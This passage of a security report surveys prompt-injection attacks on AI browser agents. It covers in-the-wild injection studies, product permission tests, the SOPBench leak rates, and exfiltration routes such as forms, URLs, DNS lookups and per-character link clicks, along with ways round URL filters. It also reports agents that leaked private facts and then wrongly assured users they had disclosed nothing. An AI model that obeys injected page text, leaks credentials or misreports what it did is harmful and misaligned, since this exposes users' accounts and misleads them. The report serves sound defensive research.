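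The attackers' aims also differed from those in the Comet demonstration. The largest group, 8,894 injections, was meant to spoil the AI's output, for example by making it produce random numbers. Another 4,093 were meant to stop AI systems from using personal information or copyrighted text, 3,096 to expose AI bots, and 1,521 to promote a product, a source or a person. Only 13 injections, on 10 hosts, were meant to extract data. Nine of those were aimed at the system's hidden developer instructions and four at other kinds of secrets. Site operators themselves had placed about 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl data. Only 1.8% were in comments and other user contributions, like the Reddit comment in Brave's demonstration.

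Unit 42 reported on attacks that its monitoring found on live websites in March 2026. In its data, 28.6% of injections were meant to make an AI system produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data, and 9.5% to get content past an AI moderator. Some pages contained instructions for an agent to spend the user's money, including one to buy running shoes and two to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Another page contained a request for a company's contact data. Unit 42 does not give the total number of pages or injections, so its percentages cannot show how common such attacks are.

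Both studies found injections in visible text, but in very different proportions. Unit 42 classed 37.8% of its cases as visible plain text, more than any other category. Khodayari and colleagues found that only about 5% of the injections in ordinary page elements were visible to people, and that most of the others they could still find were hidden. The two teams collected their data differently, and Unit 42 did not explain how it selected its pages, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for the whole web.

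Other security companies have found attempts at theft. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes injections that the security company Forcepoint found on public websites. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, the attackers' aims included financial fraud and the theft of API keys, which are secret codes that programs use to access online services. API keys are credentials, so attempts to steal credentials through web pages are no longer limited to researchers' demonstrations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports on two campaigns that the security company Zscaler discovered. The attackers pushed their pages up the search results so that agents would be more likely to find them. One page posed as software documentation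 to carry out a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service.

Google also searched several editions of Common Crawl and published its results in April 2026. It found a small number of injections aimed at stealing data. Most were simple, and one of its examples was apparently a website author's experiment. It did not find significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025. But injections that Google classed as malicious increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the increase could represent many new pages or only a few.

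Khodayari and colleagues, Unit 42 and Google report no case of an injected page stealing a login code or password from a real user. That is some evidence that such thefts were rare or absent in early 2026, but the studies were not well placed to detect them because they examined pages and did not follow what happened to people who visited them with an AI browser. The two Common Crawl searches also missed most large social networks, any page that a site shows only to agents, and injections without the usual phrases, so they could easily have missed a comment like the one in Brave's demonstration.

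## What the agent can reach with the user's accounts

The agent's access limits the damage an injected instruction can do. If the agent can only write summaries, an attacker can make it write a false one, but if it can also open the user's mailbox, the attacker may get a login code.

### Acting as the user

An agent's requests in the user's browser carry the user's session cookies, so an email that the agent sends appears in the sent folder like any other. The agent normally works in the user's accounts with all the user's rights, and has no separate account whose access could be restricted. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) lists credentials, email accounts and calendars among the sensitive information in a browser that an agent can access.

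Even the most limited assistants see some private data. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested this with their page about Alice's favourite animals, which listed pigs if the browser had a certain cookie and cows if it did not. The assistants in all seven products answered "pigs". In Agent Mode, ChatGPT Atlas did so only after the testers had switched on its logged-in setting. So a user who asks any of these assistants to summarise an open email is giving it that email. The products differ in what the assistant can reach beyond the open page.

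Some AI assistants are extensions, or add-ons, that a user installs in an ordinary browser. According to OpenAI's guide *Codex Chrome extension*, Chrome may ask users installing the extension for the company's Codex agent to let it "read and change all your data on all websites" and use the page debugger, a tool for inspecting and controlling pages. Anthropic's Claude extension also needs the debugger, which Anthropic says Claude uses to click, type and take screenshots.

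The permissions are this broad because the developers cannot know which sites a user will want help with. By default, Codex asks the user before it interacts with each new website, but this check is part of OpenAI's software, and Chrome has already given the extension access to every site.

### A confused deputy

David C compared language models to a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority. The usual example is a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, on a shared computer. The compiler has permission to write to the billing file because it records each use there. Ordinary users cannot write to that file, but they can choose the name of the file where the compiler saves its output. If a user enters the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrites the bills. No permission check fails, because the user is allowed to run the compiler and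 the compiler is allowed to write to the file. The checks do not cover whose request the compiler is carrying out.

A browser agent can use the user's logged-in sessions, and it reads text from both the user and the page. If injected text makes it open the mailbox, the mail service accepts the request because the session cookie is valid. Neither the mail service nor the browser checks whether the instruction came from the user or from a stranger's comment on the page.

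Attackers have used browsers as confused deputies before. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes the visitor's browser send a request to another site, such as an order to transfer money, and the browser attaches the visitor's cookie. Web developers learned to put a random token in their sites' forms and reject any request without it. The same-origin policy prevents the attacker's page from reading the token. Browsers now also withhold many cookies from requests that a different site triggers.

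Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) compares attacks on browser agents with request forgery, an older type of attack. The firm exploited several agentic browsers, with results ranging from spreading false information to leaking data between sites, and it attributes these results to inadequate isolation. Defences against request forgery do not help much here, because an agent can open the site's real page, receive a form with a valid token and submit it as the user would.

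The same-origin policy fails for a related reason. As Wang and colleagues explain, when a script tries to read data, the browser compares the origin of the script's page with the origin of the data. An agent moves data without triggering this comparison. It reads an email with the browser's own tools, and the text enters the model's context, where nothing records which site it came from. When the agent types the text into a box on another site, the browser treats it as if the user had typed it. SOPGuard, a defence Wang and colleagues propose, would record which site the text came from.

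### What seven products allowed

Public documentation is often a poor guide to an agent's access and safeguards. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 widely used AI agents, including Comet and Atlas, and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Roesner and Kohlbrenner instead tested the products by hand in early 2026 and presented the results at a workshop that April.

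They used the same method as for hidden text, but spread the facts about Alice over pages on two different domains. Some facts were in frames, which are areas of a web page that display another page, often from a different site. Websites use frames for advertisements, videos and payment forms. Under the same-origin policy, the outer page and a frame from another origin cannot read each other's contents.

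The researchers credited an agent with an ability if they saw it at least once. They gave Atlas's Agent Mode access to the user's cookies and let Claude for Chrome act without approval for each step. More cautious settings might have produced different results.

| Product | Read frames from other origins | Read other tabs (different origin) | Read masked passwords | Typed into pages at the user's request | Ran its own JavaScript |
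|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | No | Only by switching to Agent Mode | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | Yes, in Auto Browse mode | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No | No |
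| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

The column on tabs covers only tabs the user already had open. If an agent can open pages, a mailbox does not need to be open already, because the agent can open it itself, as Comet did in Brave's demonstration.

The risk depends more on the combination of an agent's abilities than on any one of them. Copilot read tabs from different origins without asking for permission, but it could not type into any page, so injected text could not make it post a secret in a comment. Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet could all read content from one origin and type it into a page on another.

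Two of the agents read passwords that the user had typed and that the screen showed only as dots. The page still contains the characters behind the dots. When the researchers asked Claude how it had read the password, it answered that it used a tool that reads the page's DOM. A model's account of its own workings is not always reliable, but this one fits the result, since a screenshot would have shown only dots.

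Claude for Chrome could also add JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, to a page and run it. In the tests, it used JavaScript to change the background colour of a page and of a frame from another origin. Roesner and Kohlbrenner consider running added JavaScript the most dangerous ability on their list, because code that an agent adds to a page can do whatever the page's own code can do there. For this reason, they advise users to be particularly cautious with Claude for Chrome.

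A "no" in the table can mean that the browser does not provide an ability or that the model refused to use it. The difference matters because an attacker may be able to make a model drop a refusal, but can't make it use a tool it doesn't have. In Firefox, the model has no way to read frames. When the user clicks a button to summarise the page, Firefox writes a prompt containing the text of the outer page and shows it to the user. The model gets nothing else, so injected text can't make it read a frame. Atlas without Agent Mode is less clear. It sometimes included text from frames in early experiments but never in the final ones, which suggests that the model had the text and had stopped using it.

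### The theft on ChatGPT Atlas

Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out a complete data theft against one product, Atlas in Agent Mode. The user opened the attacker's page, which displayed a page from another origin in a frame, and the agent summarised both. The agent then followed an instruction on the attacker's page to type the summary into a form there, which automatically sent it to the attacker's server. The attacker's own scripts could read anything the agent typed into the form, though not the framed page itself.

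The attack also worked in the other direction, with a malicious frame taking content from the page around it. This version is more dangerous in practice because many ordinary pages contain advertising frames, while an attacker could rarely get a user's mailbox to load inside a malicious page. Sites with private data often refuse to appear in other sites' frames, and browsers may withhold the login cookie there. The University of Washington, where the researchers work, compares the attack to an advertisement on an email site taking information from the user's emails. If the open email contained a login code, an agent could leak that too.

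The test showed that once the agent followed the injected instruction, nothing else in the browser stopped the data from moving between origins. Because the test used the researchers' own pages, invented data and a simplified injection, it does not show how well Atlas resisted realistic attempts.

### Products with only the preconditions

Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the preconditions for the same theft, but the researchers did not find an injection that worked on them. In a basic test, the user told the agent to take any actions the page specified, and the page contained directions to type two words into a form. Atlas in Agent Mode complied, but the other three refused, and one replied, "I cannot follow instructions that are embedded in web content". These refusals are weak evidence of safety because the researchers made no serious attempt to write a better injection.

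Stronger evidence came in June 2026 with LayerX's BioShocking attack. The Hacker News (2026) lists Comet and the Claude extension among the tools that sent a user's credentials to an attacker. LayerX thus found a working injection for two of the three products within about five months of the Washington tests. The third, Chrome with Gemini, was not one of LayerX's six targets. According to The Next Web's *"BioShocking" tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords*, LayerX wants agents to ask before they copy data from a logged-in account, such as a GitHub repository, which stores a project's code online.

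The same access also lets a malicious page act on other sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner call this cross-origin action forgery and think it is possible in all four of the more powerful products if an injection succeeds. They demonstrated part of it with Claude for Chrome. A frame contained instructions to change the page around it, and Claude did so by running JavaScript, but only after the user confirmed. The theft on Comet required the agent to act on another site in this way, by filling in Perplexity's login form.

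An agent's memory can also carry information between sites. Near the end of the experiments, the researchers asked Comet which animals Alice liked, and it listed seven that it had gathered from past conversations and pages. Atlas and Chrome with Gemini also used information from earlier chats in other tabs. A malicious page could exploit this without injecting instructions. For example, a fake bank site could display a false telephone number, which the agent might later give the user as the bank's real one.

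### The companies' replies

The researchers sent their findings to all seven companies more than 60 days before publication. Their three accounts of the replies differ:

| Account | Acknowledged the findings | Declined the report | Did not reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop paper | Brave, Google, Microsoft | OpenAI | Anthropic, Firefox, Perplexity |
| Researchers' web page | Brave, Google, Microsoft | OpenAI, Firefox | Anthropic, Firefox |
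| University news article | Brave, Google, Microsoft (described as "really good exchanges") | OpenAI, Perplexity | Anthropic, Firefox |

The web page lists Firefox twice and leaves out Perplexity, so the first "Firefox" is probably a mistake for Perplexity. Perplexity may have declined after the researchers finished the paper, which would explain the other difference. In all three accounts, OpenAI declined the report and Anthropic did not answer. According to the paper, OpenAI declined because the researchers did not have a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. That description is fair, since the test used a simplified injection, but the report was mainly about what the browser allows after an injection succeeds.

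Microsoft supported the research with gifts, and its Edge browser was among the more restricted products. The researchers have published their prompts and test pages, so others can repeat the work.

### How often agents leaked data between sites

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called SOPBench to measure how often agents carry private data from one origin to another. Each run of the main test has two stages. First, the user asks the agent to do a task that involves private information on a source page. There are ten kinds of source page:

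- online shops, banks and airlines;
- email, calendars and messages;
- HR portals and document workspaces;
- health insurers and pharmacies.

The user then goes to a page on another site and asks the agent for something ordinary, such as a reply to a comment. This page imitates X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit or Google Forms and contains injected instructions to write the private information there. The agent still has that information in its history from the first task. The run counts as a leak only if the agent's text exactly matches the data the attacker wanted. Paraphrases and partial copies do not count, so the true leak rates may be somewhat higher.

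The researchers tested five browsers: two older research systems (VisualWebArena and SeeAct), a newer open-source browser (BrowserOS), Comet and Atlas. They ran each combination of source and destination 100 times on the open-source systems.

When BrowserOS used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the source was an email page, it leaked the data to a Reddit page in 28% of runs, to an X page in 27%, and to Google Forms in 100%. An attacker can own a form and write all its questions, and the user has already asked the agent to fill it in, so a request for private data probably looks more like part of the task there than in a Reddit comment. The rate of leaks to Reddit also varied with the source of the data, from 3% for an HR portal to 42% for an online shop.

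The software around the model also seems to matter. Using the same GPT-5.4 model, SeeAct leaked email data to X in 100% of runs, compared with 27% for BrowserOS. BrowserOS's standing instructions warn the model about prompt injection, which may explain some of the difference, although the two systems differ in other ways.

These figures are for injections that the researchers wrote by hand. They also used an automated method in which one model wrote many versions of an injection, another scored how well each worked on the browser, and the next round started from the best ones. In BrowserOS, these injections raised the leak rate from 28% to 68% for email to Reddit, and from 27% to 62% for email to X. An attacker could install the browser and refine injections in the same way, so a determined attacker would probably achieve higher rates than the handwritten injections did.

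The researchers had to test Comet and Atlas manually, so they ran each combination only three times and used only handwritten injections. The table gives the number of runs that leaked data from an email page.

| Browser and model | X | Discord | GitHub | Reddit | Google Forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, GPT-5.4 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Comet, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
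| Comet, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Atlas, GPT-5.5 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Three runs are too few to compare individual cells. An agent that leaks half the time has a one-in-four chance of leaking in all three runs or in none. The totals are more informative. Comet leaked email data in 31 of 45 runs and Atlas in 12 of 15. These totals show that leaks were common in both products under these conditions, but not that either was safer.

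Most of the pages were synthetic, generated by GPT-5.4 to resemble real sites, which kept real people's data out of the experiment. The researchers also tested BrowserOS on a small number of saved copies of real pages. Running GPT-5.4, it leaked email data to X in 58% of runs and to Google Forms in 97%. The rate for X was about twice as high as on the synthetic pages, so there is no sign that the synthetic pages exaggerated the problem.

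A larger difference from the attack on Comet is that the agent in SOPBench had already handled the private data at the user's request. It did not have to leave the page, open a mailbox and search for a code, and the model could have failed or refused at any of those steps. The user had also asked it to write something on the destination page, whereas a person who wants a summary has not asked for any comment or form entry. The email pages included receipts, account notices and travel confirmations, and the researchers did not report separate results for login codes. The leak rates therefore show how often a malicious page could get private data already in the agent's context, not how often a request for a summary would end in a stolen code.

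### Leaks without an attacker

Wang and colleagues also tested whether agents would leak data without an injection. They placed a page with private information in a frame on a page from another site. The user then asked the agent to do something harmless, such as summarise the whole page and write the summary in a text box on the outer page. BrowserOS copied private data from the frame into the outer page in 100% of runs, with all three models and every combination of pages tested.

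The agent had done what the user asked. The user might not have known that part of the page came from another site, and the browser did not warn them. There was no injected instruction, so training a model to ignore injected instructions would not prevent this kind of leak.

The 100% figure applies only to this arrangement. The researchers saw no leaks when the agent visited the two pages one after the other and neither contained an injection. The arrangement is also uncommon because sites with private data rarely load with the user's login inside another site's frame, which also limited one version of the Atlas attack.

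### Changes since the tests

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that the company has retired Atlas, which it had scheduled to stop working on 9 August 2026. The Atlas results are therefore for a browser that people can no longer use, but OpenAI has moved the same kind of agent into other products.

OpenAI says the ChatGPT extension for Chrome lets ChatGPT work in the user's regular browser, including on sites where they are already signed in. Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* that an update on 15 October 2026 let the extension gather information from all the user's open tabs in its Chat mode. In its Work mode, it can control the tabs, fill in forms and send messages. Atlas in Agent Mode did not read other open tabs in the Washington tests, so the newer extension can reach more in this respect.

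OpenAI also offers browsers that are separate from the user's own. One is built into the ChatGPT desktop app, and OpenAI says users can sign in to sites there as needed. Another runs in the cloud. Notebookcheck reports that this cloud browser has its own cookies and logins and cannot use the sessions or saved passwords in the user's ordinary browser. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes the same separation. An agent in either browser has no access to the user's mailbox until the user signs in to their email there. An injection could then exploit that session.

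Anthropic has changed the permission settings in its Chrome extension, and the mode that Roesner and Kohlbrenner used is now called "Skip all approvals", according to the company's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. In the newer version of the side panel, Claude by default checks each of its own actions for signs of data theft or prompt injection and blocks those it considers unsafe. In every mode, according to the guide, Claude is supposed to ask before entering potentially sensitive information into a website and is prohibited from carrying out instructions in emails or web content.

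These rules would prevent most of the attacks described here if Claude always followed them, but the guide warns that no defence is perfect. It also states that nothing automatically checks Claude's actions in "Skip all approvals" mode. In that mode, the rules presumably depend on the model's own behaviour, which an injection attack tries to change.

Anthropic now also has a separate browser in its Claude Cowork product. Anthropic says Claude cannot see the user's saved logins there unless the user imports them from another browser. The import screen labels banking and email sites and lists them first, but every site is selected by default. A user who accepts the default selection gives the agent access to their mailbox.

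## How the stolen secret leaves the browser

When an agent reads a login code, the code enters the agent's context, but the attacker cannot see it yet. The theft succeeds only if the agent then puts the code somewhere the attacker can read it.

### Four zones and four flows

In January 2026 Trail of Bits published a model of how data move through an AI browser, based on its security tests of several products. It did not name the products because their makers declined to coordinate the disclosure. The model has four trust zones, between which data should not move unchecked:

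- the chat context, which includes the conversation history and the parts of the agent that run on the user's computer;
- third-party servers, which often run the model and receive whatever the agent sends it;
- browsing origins, meaning the websites the user visits, each with its own private data;
- the external network, meaning the rest of the internet, including attackers' sites.

Each of the agent's tools can move data between these zones. Trail of Bits describes four kinds of improper flow:

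| Flow | Trail of Bits' name | From | To | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text enters the chat | INJECTION | External network | Chat context | The agent reads a malicious page |
| Private data enter the chat | CTX_IN | Browsing origins | Chat context, and often third-party servers | The agent opens the mailbox |
| Chat data change the user's sites | REV_CTX_IN | Chat context | Browsing origins | The agent logs the user in to an account |
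| Chat data go out | CTX_OUT | Chat context | External network | The agent opens an address that contains private data |

Injection alone can produce false answers. The testers used a shared text file and a PDF to make an agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. To hide the manipulation, they also injected an instruction to describe a document about butterflies if the user asked for a summary of the text file.

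An attacker who injects instructions can leak the chat if the agent can send data out. In one test, the agent put the user's name into a web address and opened it. If the agent can also bring private data into the chat, the attacker can steal data from any service where the user is logged in. Even a web search can supply private data. The testers had an agent search for nearby restaurants, work out the user's city from the results and send it to them.

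The theft from Comet combined the same three flows. Its last step, posting a reply on Reddit, also changed a site where the user was logged in, so one action can belong to two of the four classes. Trail of Bits therefore counts any tool that can interact with web pages as a possible way for data to leave the browser.

Another of its attacks began with a direct message on Instagram. When the user asked for a summary of the message, the agent collected contact names or pieces of other conversations, which it could send back through the Instagram chat. The malicious text, the private data and the chat used to send it were all on one origin, so a rule that only stopped agents from carrying data between origins would not have prevented this theft.

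### Gmail as a missing piece of the page

Trail of Bits' audit of Comet in April 2025 shows how these flows combine in practice. In the simplest of its attacks, the data took this path:

1. The user asked for a summary of the attacker's page. According to the page, its text was in three pieces at three other addresses on the same site.
2. The agent opened the first address. The attacker's server responded with a redirect, a standard message that makes a browser load a different address, in this case Gmail.
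3. The browser followed the redirect with the user's session cookie attached, so Gmail returned the user's mail.
4. The agent copied the mail as the first piece of the page and collected the other two pieces from the attacker's site.
5. The agent opened one more address on that site, supposedly to combine the pieces. It had written the text of all three into the address, so the attacker's server received the emails.

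Any website can redirect a visitor to Gmail, but in an ordinary browser the same-origin policy stops that site from reading the visitor's mail. Here the agent read the mail and sent it to the attacker.

All the addresses in the instructions belonged to the site the user had opened, so a safeguard that compared them with the user's request would not have flagged them. To catch the theft, it would have had to check where the browser ended up after the redirect, and then treat everything the agent sent afterwards as possibly containing mail.

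Two other attacks in the audit used the same redirect with different excuses. In one, the agent had to copy the text of an "abuse detection page" to prove that it was not abusing the site. In the other, a fake security policy required it to submit the page's content to a validator. After receiving the mail, the validator returned a message rating the content safe with 98% confidence. The redirect was useful but not essential. In the attack with a fake message from the user, the agent went to Gmail and sent the mail to the attacker without being redirected.

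### Replies and forms

A public reply is the easiest route for an attacker to watch, because anyone can open the page. To stop it, a filter would have to prevent the agent from posting or check each post for private data.

Even a message that stays in the user's own mailbox can leak data. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email the user without asking for approval. An email can contain images stored on an outside server, and displaying one sends a request to its address. If the agent had written private data into that address, the attacker received the data when the user opened the email.

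An attacker can also use a form that submits itself, as in the theft on ChatGPT Atlas. This is an old technique. *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery* (Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, 2008) gives an example in which a script submits a form through an invisible frame, so the visitor sees nothing happen.

If the browser asks for the user's approval only when the agent clicks the submit button, it may ask too late, because the page's script can read the text box before the click. A filter would have to stop the agent from typing private data into the page.

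### Web addresses

When a browser requests a web page, it sends the site the full address, including any data the agent has added. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log these addresses, so an attacker can read the data in their own server's logs. The request may happen in the background, for example when the software loads an image or link preview.

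The user may therefore get an ordinary summary while the agent sends the data out. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) reports 480 trials in which a user asked a test agent to summarise a page. The attack succeeded in about 89% of them, and checks on the agent's final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. The agent used a small model with minimal instructions and had the secret in its context from the start, so the 89% figure is a poor guide to the attack's success rate in current browsers. The weakness of the checks applies more widely, because a harmless answer is no evidence that the agent's requests were harmless.

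One possible filter is a list of trusted sites. But OpenAI points out that many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request can start at a trusted site and end at the attacker's. Some trusted sites also accept data from anyone. Willison gives two examples:

- Anthropic's Claude Cowork could connect only to listed domains, but these included Anthropic's own service for developers. Researchers at PromptArmor had the agent upload the user's files there, to an account that an attacker controlled.
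- The default list for the browser in Google's Antigravity, a programming tool, included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and read the requests that reach it.

OpenAI checks the whole address, not just the site. ChatGPT can open an address automatically if a separate web crawler, which has no access to users' data, has already found it on the public web. An address containing a user's login code would almost certainly fail this test. ChatGPT would then look for another way to do the task or ask the user first. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the check also covered pages that Atlas opened. The check does not make other routes safe, since an agent can type a code into a comment on a page with a public address.

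### Searches and host names

Trail of Bits also sent data out through Google Search. Its agent searched for the private data together with very unusual words. The testers could then monitor those words in Google Search Console, a service that shows website owners which searches led to their pages. The agent contacted only Google, so a filter would have to examine the search terms to catch the leak.

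Search Console usually takes at least several hours to show new searches, so this route is better suited to names and email addresses than to a code that expires within ten minutes.

Attackers can extract data faster through some search tools. In September 2025, according to Willison, Abi Raghuram showed that the search tool in Notion, an app for notes and documents, accepted web addresses as well as search terms. Hidden text in a PDF made Notion's agent give the tool an address that pointed to the attacker's site and included a list of clients. Removing support for addresses would have closed this route, but not the one through Search Console.

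Trail of Bits also extracted data through the domain name system, which a browser uses to look up a site's host name before connecting. The testers put private data in front of an approved domain, making a host name that ended in `wikipedia.org` but did not exist. The browser could not open the page, but the lookup had already sent the data over the network.

If the attacker doesn't own the domain being looked up, they can read the data only by watching the user's network traffic, and only if the lookup is unencrypted. Most people who might leave a comment on Reddit can't do that. Owning the domain makes it easier, because a lookup for any name under it can reach a name server that the attacker runs. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) therefore considers blocking outgoing connections largely pointless if public DNS lookups are still allowed. A filter has to reject the made-up name before the lookup,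 and approving every name under a trusted domain is not strict enough.

### Twenty bits

Some of these routes can carry whole emails, but a login code contains very little information. A random six-digit code has 1,000,000 possible values, which is about 19.9 bits (log2 of 1,000,000). One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers, so 20 such answers are enough to identify the code.

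Sites can use six-digit codes safely because they limit wrong guesses, as NIST requires. The limit also makes a partial leak less useful, because an attacker who learns three of the digits still has 1,000 combinations to try. But the limit gives no protection once all six digits have leaked.

An attacker can collect the digits without having the agent write them anywhere. If a page offers several links and the agent chooses one according to the next part of the code, the attacker's server learns that part from the page that the agent requests. With more links to choose from, the agent needs fewer clicks:

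| Links to choose from | Bits per click | Clicks for a six-digit code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 20 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 6 |
| 26 | 4.70 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 2 |

Researchers have used this method against real products. By September 2025, ChatGPT would open web addresses only exactly as given and refused to add data to them. *ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, got around this with a ready-made address for each letter and digit, which ChatGPT opened one after another to spell out the secret. Requests can arrive in the wrong order, so Radware also made separate addresses for each position in the text, which takes 60 addresses for a six-digit code. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025, almost three months after Radware reported it.

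Anthropic's Claude chat had a similar restriction. Its tool for fetching pages could open addresses that the user had entered or a search had returned, and could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Willison (2026) describes how Ayush Paul exploited this with a site where Claude had to find the user's profile by following links one letter at a time. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer from Claude's memory of past conversations. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages. The same restriction would hardly be practical for a browser agent, because following links is a large part of its work.

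OpenAI's check for public addresses makes the method harder but does not rule it out. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that the owner of a large blog probably already has 36 pages in OpenAI's index, enough to assign one to each letter and digit. The article suggests stopping the agent from opening the same address twice in a session. This would interfere with sending a code such as 442917, which repeats a digit, but an attacker with 60 indexed pages could again use a different set of ten for each position.

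A filter that searches outgoing data for the code can also miss it, because each request may contain only one digit or none. Lan and colleagues found that splitting a secret across several requests reduced the leakage measured in any single request by 73% and got past simple filters.

The agent can also express the secret in another form, such as words instead of digits. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested rules that told a model to keep a secret. A ban on revealing it "in any form" reduced leaks from 31.9% to zero, but the rate was 48.8% when the rule named only specific behaviours. The paper also reported no leaks in 48 valid trials of the ChatGPT product, although the model leaked in up to 100% of trials through OpenAI's developer interface. The product evidently had some protection that the model alone lacked, but the tests could not identify it.

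Agents can leak a few bits of private information through the options they choose, even with no attacker involved. In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had agents learn a private fact on one site and then do a task on another, where they could choose a general option or one that matched the fact. For example, an agent that had seen the user's trade union membership could register the user for an event through the union or as an individual. Although the user had told the agents not to share personal details, they chose the revealing option in 61.1% of sessions. In 34.5% of those sessions, they wrongly assured the user that they had disclosed nothing. Such choices would not reveal a login code to an ordinary site, because its options do not correspond to digits, but an attacker can build a site whose options do.

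### Signing the user into the attacker's account

The reverse attack signs the user into the attacker's account, so it requires no stolen secret. Trail of Bits built a page containing injected instructions and a login link that the attacker had requested from a site for an account they controlled. When the user asks for a summary of the page, the agent opens the link, and the site signs the user's browser into that account.

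The user may not notice the change and may enter private information, which the attacker can read later by logging in to the same account. In Trail of Bits' terms, the attack needs only injection and a change to one of the user's sites. The agent sends out no private data, so a filter that checks its requests for secrets will find none.

Barth and colleagues described the original form of this attack in 2008 and called it login cross-site request forgery. A malicious page submitted the attacker's username and password to a site's login form through the visitor's browser. If the site was a search engine, the visitor's later searches could appear in the attacker's search history. On PayPal, a dishonest merchant could sign a customer into the merchant's account just before the customer added a credit card, so the card would be added to the merchant's account.

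Barth and colleagues found that developers often left the usual defence, a secret token, out of login forms. Sites tie the token to the user's session, which a visitor doesn't have before logging in. Sites can solve this by creating a temporary session before login. A site that sends login links can similarly accept a link only in the browser that requested it. In Trail of Bits' attack, the attacker would have requested the link in a different browser, so this check would have stopped the site from logging the user in.

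## Which secrets are exposed: login codes, saved passwords, password vaults and passkeys

A secret is useful to an attacker only if the agent can read it and it still works when someone else uses it. The login code in the attack on Comet met both conditions. Other credentials meet them to different degrees. A passkey, which logs a person in with a cryptographic signature, meets neither.

| Secret | Can a hijacked agent read it? | Does it work for someone else? | Usual lifetime |
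|---|---|---|---|
| Code or link sent by email | Yes, if the user is logged in to their email | Usually | Minutes to a day |
| Code sent by text message | Only if the message appears in the browser | Usually | Up to 10 minutes |
| Code from an authenticator app | Only if the code appears in the browser | Usually | About 30 seconds |
| Saved password | Yes, once it is in a page or file the agent can open | Yes, unless the site wants a second proof of identity | Until the user changes it |
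| Passwords in an unlocked vault | Yes, if the agent can open the vault's website | Yes, with the same exception | Until the user changes them |
| Session cookie | Usually not | Usually | Until the session ends |
| Passkey | No | No | Until the user removes it |

### Codes sent by email

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63B-4, 2025) give three reasons for banning login codes by email. A thief may need only a password to open the mailbox, someone may intercept the message in transit, or an attacker may reroute it by tampering with the domain name system. A hijacked agent resembles the first case, though the guidelines don't list it.

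The guidelines are more lenient about account recovery. A site may email a recovery code and accept it for up to 24 hours, compared with 10 minutes for one sent by text message. An attacker like the one in the Comet demonstration could then have up to a day to use the emailed code.

NIST also requires sites to notify the account holder of every recovery. If the mailbox that received the code is the account's only contact address besides a postal address, the site must also send a letter. The letter helps if the thief deletes the emailed warning, but it arrives long after the theft.

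Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, has used recovery codes in an attack on Anthropic's Chrome extension. Its *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes how the attack began with one malicious email and a request to summarise the inbox, and ended with the takeover of the victim's Slack, X and Claude accounts, partly through password resets. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker can start a login or a reset, then have the agent watch Gmail for the code and pass it on. Zenity reports that the attack worked even when Claude was set to ask before acting.

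In part of this attack, a script in the browser used the victim's Gmail session to collect the emails, then sent them to the attacker, so their text did not have to pass through the model's context. A safeguard that checked only the model's input and output could have missed the theft.

### Codes on a phone

Text messages normally arrive on a phone, where a browser agent cannot see them, but some services also show them in a browser tab, where an agent can read a code as easily as in an email. Anthropic warns that Claude's screenshots capture whatever is visible in the tabs where it is working. In another of Zenity's attacks, ChatGPT Atlas sent phishing messages from the victim's WhatsApp account, which shows that agents can use messaging sites.

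NIST classes codes sent over the telephone network as "restricted", the only login method with this status. An organisation that uses them must explain the risks to its users, offer an alternative, and plan ahead in case NIST stops accepting them. One risk is that a thief gets the victim's number moved to another phone. However, a code on a separate phone is better protected from a browser agent than a code in a mailbox.

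The same applies to an authenticator app on a phone, whose codes usually change every 30 seconds. Many password managers can also generate these codes on the computer. If a user keeps the password and the code generator in one vault, an agent that gets into the vault may find both proofs of identity.

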